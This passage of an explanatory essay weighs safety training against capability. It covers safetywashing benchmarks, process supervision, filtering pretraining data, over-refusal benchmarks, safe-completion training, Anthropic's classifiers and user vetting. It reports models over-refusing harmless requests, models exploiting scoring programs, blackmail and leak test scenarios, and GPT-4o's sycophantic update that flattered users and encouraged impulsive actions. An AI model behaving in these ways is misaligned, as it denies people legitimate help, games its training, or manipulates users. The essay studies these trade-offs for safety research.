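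Sun and colleagues avoided part of the capability loss in exchange for longer training, and any method that protects a chosen sample of tasks may instead harm performance on tasks outside it. But these trade-offs can't explain every improvement, since Niu and colleagues preserved mathematics and programming performance without lengthening each training step.

### From small open models to frontier models

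The models in these studies had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. None was a frontier model (one of the most capable available), and it is unclear how the capability loss changes with size within this range. When Sun and colleagues gave ordinary safety training to three sizes of Qwen model, the IFEval score fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion weights, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. Young's geometric account suggests that accidental overlap between abilities should shrink in larger models, but these results are too few and too irregular to confirm it.

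Frontier developers may also train their models differently from the researchers who study them. Huang and colleagues call their two-stage process a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. They quote DeepSeek's description of a final stage that improved helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning. A company that trains for safety and reasoning together could avoid much of the forgetting that Huang and colleagues measured. Tice and colleagues left out several training methods common at leading laboratories, and say they don't know how their results will change with scale.

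The safety goals also differ. Most of these experiments taught models to refuse plainly harmful requests, which may require only a small change. A model that works for hours with access to other software also has to notice when an ordinary task becomes unsafe, and that judgement may draw on the same reasoning that makes it capable. Tice and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they used multiple-choice questions because their models were too weak for long tasks.

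The lesson about method probably applies more widely, since any developer can choose unsuitable examples or change more of a model than necessary, but the size of the loss may differ. A frontier developer could measure it by copying the model just before safety training, training the copy on ordinary data for the same length of time, and comparing it with the safety-trained model on long tasks as well as benchmarks.

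## When safety scores only track capability

The experiments in the previous section tested one model before and after safety training. Comparing different models is easier, but safety and capability can then appear to rise together only because of how a benchmark measures safety. Suppose a developer trains a larger model, and the score on a truthfulness test rises from 50 to 65 percent. If the test mostly rewards knowing facts, the developer can advertise a more knowledgeable model as a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the benchmarks that make this possible in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

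### Correlating safety with capability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that all twelve benchmarks had the same average and spread.

They then combined the twelve scores into one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. That number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the twelve scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. A large Mixtral model scored 4.85 and a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored −7.56.

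Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation with capability behaves much like another capability benchmark. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in the safety ranking that capability accounts for. At 0.8, that share is 64 percent, and the other 36 percent comes from something else, including chance. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

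| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Conversation quality, as graded by another model | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
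| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | HarmBench, with three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, which test how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and behavior may be general, but warn against relying on it without measuring. More capable models also score as less safe on WMDP, which is unsurprising because a model gets a better safety score by answering more questions wrong.

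Two measures of the same safety goal can also differ in how closely they track capability. Imagine one model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.24 while the second scores 0.09. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 for a measure that compares confidence with accuracy without rewarding accuracy itself.

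The choice of questions also affects whether a safety score tracks capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that give too little information to answer and others that give enough. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the answerable ones. BBQ includes the answerable questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported them as a safety metric.

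### Newer models

The models that Ren and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made a similar comparison with models released in 2024 and 2025. Their capability score combined only MMLU and GPQA. (Researchers had also used GPQA in safety experiments, but in Ren and colleagues' results it had a correlation of 0.78 with capability.)

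Across about 20 models, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks. On the safety tests, its correlation was −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to about 40 models, the two safety correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance.

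A correlation across only a few models can be misleading, as the study's early data showed. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Other recent results are also mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 points on capability and by only 0.11 on avoiding harm. But *LPS-Bench*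 (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that stronger models were generally safer.

These studies used different benchmarks than Ren and colleagues did, so they can't show whether TruthfulQA, for example, still tracks capability. They do support the more general finding that whether a safety score tracks capability depends on which kind of safety the benchmark measures.

A safety score can also depend on how the benchmark treats failure. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, gives an agent a higher safety score for completing less of a harmful task. A model that tries to help a criminal and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score among 18 models, but the second-lowest GPQA score.

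Failure can also make a weak model look less safe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separately scored whether the plans that models wrote for robots were workable and how well the models avoided danger (safety awareness). Between a Llama model with 3 billion weights and one with 405 billion, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5 to 52.5 percent, while safety awareness rose only from 41.4 to 52.0 percent. Multiplying the two gives a rate of safe, workable plans that rises from 0.2 to about 27 percent. If safety awareness had stayed at 41.4 percent, the rate would still have reached about 22 percent, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from better planning. *LPS-Bench* avoids both problems by leaving out failed runs, but it may then judge different models on different tasks.

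### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Even a perfect safety benchmark would not solve a deeper problem with comparing models. Suppose a researcher gives three models the same safety training.

| Model | Capability before | Safety before | Capability after | Safety after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 40 | 50 | 38 | 60 |
| Medium | 60 | 65 | 57 | 75 |
| Large | 80 | 80 | 76 | 90 |

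The more capable models are safer both before and after training, with a correlation of exactly 1 each time. Yet during training, every model lost 5 percent of its capability to gain 10 points of safety. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that the goals never conflict.

The correlation is calculated across models that differ in size, training data and often developer. A company with more money can afford both a larger model and a larger safety team, so its model may score higher on both capability and safety even if the safety work reduces capability. Measuring that loss takes experiments on a single model, like those in the previous section.

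A negative correlation between capability and safety scores across models doesn't establish that the two goals conflict. Three models that score 40, 60 and 80 on capability and 80, 65 and 50 on safety have a correlation of −1. If safety training then adds 1 point of capability and 10 points of safety to each model, both scores rise but the correlation is still −1.

Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, which removes one difference between the models. The correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. But a developer may also change its safety training from one model to the next, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

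Ren and colleagues asked a different question: whether a higher safety score reflects anything beyond greater capability. Their approach works for that. In the example, each extra point of capability comes with 0.75 points of safety before training. A model with a capability of 38 would be expected to score 48.5 for safety, but the small model scores 60 after training, which is 11.5 points more. Replacing the small model with the medium one, with no safety training, also raises the safety score by 15 points, but the medium model's greater capability accounts for the whole gain.

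A safety gain can be real even when it correlates highly with capability, since a model that understands its instructions better may cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that building larger models won't solve on its own. The risk is that past models may have become safer because developers did more safety work as they built larger ones. That can't fully explain the results for TruthfulQA, which still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among models without chat training.

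### Can the alignment tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that safety methods can make a model more capable, an effect they call a negative alignment tax. Their main example in 2024 was training on human feedback, which made GPT-4 both safer and far more useful than the pretrained version. Leading companies adopted it because they needed it to compete. Supporters consider a negative tax better than no tax, because a company would use the safe method whether or not it cared about safety.

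Critics replied that this example combines training for safety with training for helpfulness, and that the helpfulness training could account for the whole gain. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained only to be helpful, which the critics expected to be at least as useful. The experiment by Niu and colleagues partly supports this, since the copy trained for helpfulness did better than the safety copy on general knowledge but worse on school mathematics.

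The tax also depends on what else the developer could have done with the money. Suppose a safety method costs $1 million and adds 2 points of capability, but ordinary training would have added 5 points for the same price. Choosing the safety method then sacrifices 3 points, even though it improves the model. Supporters answered that some safety methods might be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. If so, the tax would be negative for those abilities.

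Other critics worried because such methods increase capability. If a method makes AI more profitable, companies will build more of it sooner. Training on human feedback might also teach a model to avoid only the mistakes that people can recognise, so that developers reach dangerous levels of capability faster and with too much confidence. Supporters think companies will pursue more capable AI anyway, and would rather they used methods that also reduce harm. Both sides could settle much of this disagreement if they knew how much of the capability gain would have happened without the safety method, and whether the safety gain would persist in more capable systems.

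### Judging research by the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already asked researchers to show that their work improves safety relative to general capability. This means first measuring how much a method improves a particular safety goal, and then how much it improves general abilities, such as accuracy at classifying images. They call an increase in general capability that comes with safety work a "capabilities externality".

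Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the rule by comparing a model that improves only on safety with one that improves on both safety and capability. They prefer the first because greater capability can either reduce harm or increase it. The dominance test counts capability as a goal, so by that test the second model is at least as good if its safety gain is as large.

They consider the objection that researchers need more capable models to study some long-term safety problems. They reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require them, and that the rest of the field will advance capability anyway. They also deny that safety and capability research are opponents, and warn against framing them that way.

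The rule can work in practice. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect unusual inputs better, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy. In the three-model example, safety training passes because it raises safety and slightly lowers capability, while switching to a larger model without safety training fails.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but an actual ratio would be undefined when capability doesn't change and, like a shadow price, would depend on the scales used. The rule also sets no limit on how much a method may reduce capability. The DirectRefusal training that reduced a reasoning model's accuracy by 31 points would pass easily, although few developers would want to use the resulting model. Researchers therefore need to report the alignment tax as well.

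Researchers can also easily satisfy the rule with words alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire for researchers to include in their papers, and *Representation Engineering* (2023), which studies ways of reading and controlling a model's internal states, includes a completed copy. In response to the question of how the work improves safety more than capability, the paper states that it "mainly improves transparency and control". Ren and colleagues, a group that included Hendrycks and Mazeika, later recommended that researchers report the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark.

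### The case of process supervision

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI claimed to have measured a negative tax. They compared two ways to train a program that scores solutions to mathematics problems. In outcome supervision, the program learns to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. In process supervision, it learns to predict whether each step is correct. If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision treats it as a success, while process supervision marks the first mistake.

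A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled about 800,000 individual steps. For each of 500 test problems, each scoring program picked the solution it rated highest from many, and the researchers checked whether the final answer was correct. Process supervision led to the right answer on 78.2 percent of the problems and beat outcome supervision regardless of how many solutions the programs chose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for outcome supervision.

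The two programs had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, better-controlled experiment. They used the large process-supervised program instead of people to label solutions, and trained small scoring programs on identical sets of solutions, changing only the kind of supervision. Process supervision again performed better, regardless of the amount of training data. They concluded that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax".

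The experiment supports only the capability half of that claim. Lightman and colleagues argued, plausibly, that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people can follow and approve, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit the scoring. But they measured only the accuracy of final answers, so the experiment lacks the safety measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule requires. They also used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment couldn't show whether process supervision makes a model behave more safely. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the method as a capability improvement of about 8 percent.

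The comparison also leaves out the effort of labeling. Lightman and colleagues argued that either method would take people similar effort if they had to judge whole solutions without an easy way to check the answer. But a computer can check most answers in mathematics with almost no human effort, while people had to label the steps. Lightman and colleagues said it was unknown how far their results would extend beyond mathematics.

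Developers of reasoning models later relied heavily on rewarding final answers. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely with automatic checks of answers in mathematics and programming. It reported that process supervision was good at choosing between finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the extra computing power. Steps were hard to define and check, and the model could learn to exploit the scoring program. Some supporters of the negative tax had cited OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, as further evidence for rewarding steps, but OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it had rewarded steps when training o1.

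If DeepSeek's experience is typical, a developer that insists on process supervision may now have to give up some capability or pay more for it. The tax could have changed from negative to positive because developers found a better alternative, even if process supervision itself got no worse. To find out whether process supervision is worth the lost capability or extra expense, researchers would need to make the measurement that was missing in 2023. They would train two reasoning models on the same problems, rewarding one for its steps and the other for its answers, and test how safely each behaves.

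## When the useful ability is itself the hazard

If a training method lowers a model's scores too much, a developer can look for a better one. But a better method may not help when the ability customers want is also what makes the model dangerous. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, more capable models scored higher on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge.

In June 2026, Anthropic described testing Mythos 5, then its most capable model, on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

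### The separability question

A dual-use ability creates a real conflict if the developer can't block the harmful use without also blocking the beneficial one. For example, suppose a defender and an attacker send the same request, both need the complete answer, and the developer knows nothing else about them. Any rule will answer both with the same probability, so no rule can serve every defender and refuse every attacker, however good the model is.

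Even a few attackers may justify refusing everyone. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, refusing them all is better when the harm from answering the attacker exceeds the total benefit of answering the other 9,999.

Developers try to avoid this conflict by making one of those assumptions false. They can block the dangerous topic, which works if legitimate users don't need it. They can restrict access to certain users, which works if the developer can tell who is asking. Or they can limit the form of the answer, which works if a defender can manage with an explanation or a repaired program but an attacker needs the working details.

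### Removing a topic before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried separation by topic at the earliest possible point, removing text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data so that the model never learned it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on equal amounts of text, one on the original data and the others on filtered data.

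The filter starts with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". It flagged about 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents for containing enough of these terms, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped them all. For the last stage of training, which uses more specialised text, they compared two versions of the filter. One dropped every flagged document, or 9.4 percent of the total. The other checked the flagged documents with a small language model trained to recognise hazardous biology and dropped only 5.0 percent of the total, so it kept nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

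O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered models with an unfiltered model that had the same design and amount of training. On one version of the WMDP biology questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities, which they measured with 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects and three tests of common sense and reading.

But the dispute about dual-use knowledge concerns abilities related to the hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately, as knowledge worth keeping, but left virology and medical genomics out of both sets of questions, explaining that these two subjects overlap heavily with the hazardous material. A doctor or researcher would also be most likely to notice a loss in these subjects.

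The hazard test has the same problem in reverse. One of its sample questions asks which viral vector delivers genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells. A wrong answer counts as a success for the filter, but a gene therapy developer needs the right one. The experiment shows that a developer can remove knowledge of one area of biology without damaging the rest of the model, but it doesn't show that no legitimate user needed that knowledge.

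Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because their developer can't vet users or screen answers after release. The filtered models held up through 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous text, more than ten times as long as earlier defences. They could still use hazardous information supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues call this a weakness in open models but a possible advantage in closed ones. A company could connect a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users only, so that access to hazardous information would depend on the user rather than the topic.

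It's unclear how well this would work in a much stronger model. Mythos 5 did the virus-shell task through general biological reasoning, so a filter aimed at that ability might have to remove a lot of ordinary biology. Cybersecurity looks even harder, because spotting a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program properly.

### Measuring over-refusal

Most developers leave dangerous knowledge in the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. To measure the over-refusal this causes, researchers collect requests that a model ought to answer and count the refusals. XSTest, an early collection, has 250 handwritten prompts, including "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" It soon became too easy, and Llama-3-70b, a 2024 model, could answer nearly all the prompts properly.

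*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a model with few safety restrictions to write harmful requests in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and then to turn each into five harmless requests that still sounded suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe, and about 80,000 passed. Roughly 1,000 of these, which several leading models had refused, form a harder test. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts, so a model can't get a perfect result by answering everything.

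Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The same pattern mostly appeared when developers updated their models.

| Earlier model → later model | Harmless prompts refused, hard set (percent) | Effect on harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 → January 2024 | 57.4 → 12.7 | Refused fewer |
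| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | 96.0 → 3.0 | Refused fewer |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro → Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.7 → 88.0 | Refused more |

The percentages look alarming partly because Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts from requests that other models had already refused. A model that refuses 88 percent of them may refuse very few ordinary requests.

A correlation across models can't establish a trade-off, as the previous section explained, but Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment on individual models. When they added an instruction to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. The instruction made both models somewhat less useful, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmless refusals rose by about 1.6 points for each point of harmful ones, compared with about 0.5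 for Mistral Large.

A developer that only makes its model more cautious should expect it to refuse more harmless requests. How many more depends on how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Better models can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. Two GPT-4 models and the later GPT-3.5 Turbo all refused between 12 and 13 percent of harmless prompts, but the GPT-4 models were much safer.

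### Permitting more kinds of answer

Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" because a model can respond helpfully without giving the harmful part of an answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a training method OpenAI built on that idea. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse. One of them, o3, fully answered one question about igniting fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information.

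The new method judges the answer instead. The model may answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with reasons and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one scoring program rates the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is h × s.

Suppose a complete answer to some question would be dangerous. With invented scores, it might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it. A model trained only to comply or refuse would not have learned to give such guidance.

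OpenAI also changed its rules. Its models used to refuse anything that resembled a request for help with wrongdoing. The new rule depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted instructions.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which used the new method but differed from o3 in many other ways. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each.

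In the controlled experiment, the new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour and reached similar conclusions.

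| Human ratings (percent) | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers rated safe | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Comparisons in which this model was more helpful | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

Biology was the hardest case, with 620 prompts related to biological risks. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, and the one with the new training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

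By the dominance test, refusal training had left OpenAI room to improve one goal without sacrificing the other. In the controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues did find one small drop in safety, on malicious prompts about illegal acts, though they think those failures were less severe.

The helpfulness scale overstates the benefit to some users. A bare refusal gets 1 point, safety advice gets 2, and a concrete alternative gets 3, even if the person needed the withheld detail. The large gain on malicious prompts therefore mostly reflects better refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims only for this improvement, keeping the refusal boundary where it is and making the response more explanatory and constructive. A biologist who needs the exact procedure and gets a polite summary with references has still been refused. The modest gain on dual-use prompts is better evidence of how much the new method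 helps such users.

### What screening costs

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs trained to do this on examples of permitted and forbidden material, which Anthropic generates from a written list of rules. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent.

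*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that running the model with these classifiers took 23.7 percent more computing power. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. This rise was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

The next design examined each answer together with the request that led to it. It more than halved successful attacks in tests by people but took 50 percent more computing power. Anthropic then added a lightweight first check, which reuses calculations the model has already made and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system uses a fortieth of the computing power of the design that ran those classifiers on every exchange. It adds about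 1 percent to the computing power needed to run the model, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

Within about a year, the newer system used less compute, refused fewer requests and resisted attacks better. The old system was therefore well inside the frontier, and its 23.7 percent compute overhead was more than this protection required.

An average of one wrong refusal in 2,000 harmless requests, or 0.05 percent, can still mean a large loss for a few people. If one harmless request in 1,000 came from an advanced biologist or chemist, and all the wrong refusals fell on them, the system would refuse half of their legitimate requests, and nobody else would notice. A company that wants to know how much legitimate use its safeguards block should therefore report refusals separately for the professions most likely to trigger them.

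### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's June 2026 release came close to a removal test. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which it gives to vetted organisations, have the same weights but different safeguards. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable when classifiers detect certain topics, including cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities.

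Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable scores about as well as Mythos where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. In early data, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never switched to the older model. The safeguards therefore removed almost no capability for most customers, and nearly all of the loss was in a few subjects.

In cybersecurity, that loss was large. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, scored closer to 10, and Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests overall, according to the system card. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block Fable's responses instead of passing requests to Opus, Fable made no progress on its offensive cyber tasks.

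A lower exploit score is a safety gain if the user is an attacker but a capability loss if the user is a defender, so it can't show whether Anthropic separated the two uses. Only tests of legitimate work, such as finding and repairing flaws, can show that.

The benefits are easier to see in biology. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. The company's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. These are the company's own assessments, but they suggest that a biologist whose questions go to Opus 4.8 loses substantial help, even if an answer from Opus 4.8 is better than a refusal.

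Anthropic doesn't claim that all of this loss was necessary. It accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner, and said it hoped to narrow them. A later release date, or more people working on the classifiers, might have removed some of the conflict.

The next release offers some evidence that better screening blocks less harmless work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the new classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, and everyone could now use the public model to find flaws in source code. But the model had also become better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin that still blocked some harmless work. The biological safeguards stayed the same. Even as screening improves, each more capable model gives the developer a reason to screen more.

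Capability scores don't measure some drawbacks of these safeguards. For example, Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to detect complex attacks and find classifier mistakes.

### Vetting the user

OpenAI drew a similar line with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the public version reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but refuses advanced requests such as creating proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. Since the public version won't create exploits, those scores presumably describe an ability that most customers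 can't use.

OpenAI also claims that Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Even if that is true of requests in general, Astra could still refuse to help a security professional with legitimate advanced work.

To restore the blocked uses, both companies vet people. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber functions first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. A developer can lift the restrictions that block a particular user's work and keep the rest.

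OpenAI measured how much access its programmes restored for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting how often models responded to advanced security requests, such as developing chains of exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary model responded to 1.5 percent of these requests and the Daybreak Blue version, without the external guardrails, to 2 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available to a more restricted tier called Daybreak Red, responded to 95 percent.

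Removing the guardrails made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company had to train GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to refuse less. Safeguards outside a model are easier to lift for a trusted user than refusals trained into it, which is an advantage of Anthropic's arrangement with Fable and Mythos. But OpenAI's test counts responses and doesn't measure their quality, and Daybreak Blue may help with plenty of defensive work that the test doesn't cover.

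Vetting requires someone to check each applicant, the checks can fail, and a trusted person can misuse access or lose control of an account. Vetting also favours established organisations. Anthropic's biology programme was to begin with a small number of researchers, and a student or an independent security researcher may have a good reason to want access but no easy way to prove it.

Anthropic lets more people benefit from a restricted model without vetting each of them for direct access. Its Claude Security product, available to all Enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code for flaws and suggest patches, which a person then reviews. Customers get the patches but not open-ended access to the model. This approach limits both who can use the model directly and what form its answers take, and it works as long as a patch is enough. A defender who needs a working exploit to prove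 that a flaw is serious still has to pass vetting for direct access.

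## User growth and revenue against safety

When a model refuses a request, the customer may tolerate it or switch to another product. Safety work can also change a product without restricting it, for example by making a chatbot less flattering. A developer can test such changes on its own users to find out whether the changes drive customers away, which benchmarks can't measure.

### Testing a safer version on users

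Companies that run websites and apps routinely use A/B tests, which give a new version to a randomly chosen group of users while the rest keep the old one. A developer could test for a conflict between safety and growth by giving one group a safer version and comparing the two groups' return visits, ratings and spending. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the version.

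The two versions should differ only in the safety change. If the safer one is also slower, users may leave because of the wait. The developer also has to measure harm in both groups, or it will learn how many users or how much revenue the safer version loses but not how much harm it prevents.

These tests can be very precise. Suppose 40 percent of users come back on a given day. With 100,000 users in each group, the developer would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 39.4 percent.

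But the result can depend on how long the test runs. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of each group still using the product every week.

| Version | After one week | After six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 80 | 60 |
| Safer version that users get used to | 76 | 62 |
| Safer version that users tire of | 81 | 52 |

People often dislike a change at first, so a one-week test can exaggerate a conflict or show one that later disappears. A new version can also attract curious people who later leave, so a one-week test can hide a conflict.

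To catch delayed effects, the developer can release the safer version to nearly everyone but keep a random group on the old one for months. It has to count everyone assigned to each group, including people who quit, because otherwise it would compare only the users who stayed. This design is ethically problematic because it leaves some people with a version that the developer believes is more harmful. If the danger is serious, the developer could instead move everyone to the safer version in random order within a few weeks, though it would learn less about later effects.

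Even a long A/B test misses anything that affects both groups equally. If a news story about harm from the old version drives away users of both versions, the difference between the groups stays the same, even though the old version caused the loss. Tests miss the effects of lawsuits and new laws for the same reason. They therefore tend to understate how much safety is worth to a business.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

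OpenAI had results from a short user test when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

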